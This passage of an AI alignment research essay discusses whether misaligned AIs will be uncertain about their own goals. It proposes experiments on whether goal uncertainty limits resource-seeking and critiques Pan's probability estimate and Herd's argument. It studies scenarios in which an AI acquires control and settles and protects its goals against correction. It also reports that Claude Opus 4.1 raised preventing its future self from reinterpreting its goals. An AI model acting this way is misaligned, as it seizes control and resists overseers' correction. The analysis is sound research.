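Researchers could turn this into a test of doubt by telling the model that the goal under threat has only a 50% chance of being its own. If the model weighs each goal by how likely it thinks the goal is to be its own, it should refuse some harms it would have accepted for a goal it was sure of. Researchers would also need to vary the features on which the theoretical arguments disagree. In the workshop example, an expected utility maximizer should take control only if it knows which product it wants or has more than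 a one in six chance of finding out in time. If a manager knows the answer and is willing to give it, the system should ask, as long as asking has little downside.

Telling a model in a prompt that its goal is uncertain would mostly test whether it can reason about a goal described to it. A more realistic test would create the doubt through training, for example by rewarding a model for two aims that conflict only in situations it has not yet met. Researchers would check that the model's predictions and choices reflected uncertainty between the two aims, then tell some copies which aim would win. If these copies did more to gain resources than the uninformed ones, that would be evidence that doubt had restrained the latter. Researchers would also need to measure the copies' aims again afterwards, in case the information had changed them.

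### How often people would know more than the AI

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* roughly estimates that people would understand a misaligned AI's goals better than the AI does 4.5% of the time. Pan gets this figure by multiplying three probabilities: a 25% chance that the AI can't learn its values by introspection, a 30% chance that it can't work them out from its past behaviour or by reasoning about what it would do in future, and a 60% chance that it can't discover them by running experiments on itself while people can.

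Pan calls these "very quick guesses", and the final estimate is sensitive to them. The self-prediction results suggest that 25% is too low for current models, although Pan's estimate concerns future ones. Raising it to 75% would triple the final estimate to 13.5%. The three conditions are also unlikely to be independent, since an AI that is bad at introspection may be bad at reflection too. If being bad at introspection made an AI twice as likely to be bad at reflection as Pan assumes, the final estimate would be 9%.

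The 4.5% figure also doesn't measure how often an AI would be in doubt. It leaves out cases in which the AI and its overseers are equally ignorant, even though the AI could be very unsure of its goal in those cases. Including them could raise the total to at most 7.5%, which is the chance on Pan's numbers that both introspection and reflection fail (25% × 30%). The 4.5% also includes AI systems that are wrongly confident they are harmless. The estimate is most useful for listing the ways an AI might find out what its goal is.

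### Herd's argument

*LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (Herd, 2025) gives reasons to think that agents will usually reflect on their goals. Herd imagines a helpful and well-behaved future agent that works on long tasks. To do them well, it must often ask why it is pursuing a subgoal, and the answer is that the subgoal serves something the user requested. The agent could stop there, but the same habit of checking might lead it to ask why it follows users' requests at all.

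An agent normally has no reason to question its highest goal, because changing that goal would not help achieve it. Herd argues that a language model does have a reason to clarify its highest goals, because they are implicit in its weights and unclear even to its developers, and an agent that misunderstands its goals will be worse at achieving them. Training on long tasks discourages a model from abandoning a task halfway, but it also rewards careful reasoning about what a task is for. Herd doubts that developers can train a model to reason well about every goal except its own. If the agent has a lasting memory, it may need to reach a conclusion about its goals only once.

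The argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent able to question its goals will do so. People can question their highest goals too, but they mostly carry on with their work. Herd accepts that an agent might decide it doesn't need a highest goal, or conclude that its goal is simply to follow instructions. He also has little evidence. As of September 2025, he had found no experiment that directly studied the effects of a model's reasoning about its goals. He had one long conversation on the subject with Claude Opus 4.1, which could follow and produce many of the arguments but needed "substantial prodding" to explore them in depth.

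Even so, the argument seriously challenges the idea that doubt about goals will last. It also weakens the hope that doubt will restrain AI systems. An AI that expects to work out its goal soon is like the workshop system that will learn which product it wants before it has to choose, and that system has good reason to acquire control. If there is no definite goal to find, the AI might instead settle on one as it reasons, and the result could depend on where it happened to start.

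Herd adds that an agent with several open-ended goals will see that they compete for its effort and that later changes could defeat all of them. This gives it a reason to settle its priorities and protect them, which would end its doubt and might make it harder to correct. He once hoped this would lock in good goals, but now thinks an agent would first want to be sure which goals to protect. In his conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, the model raised the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals.
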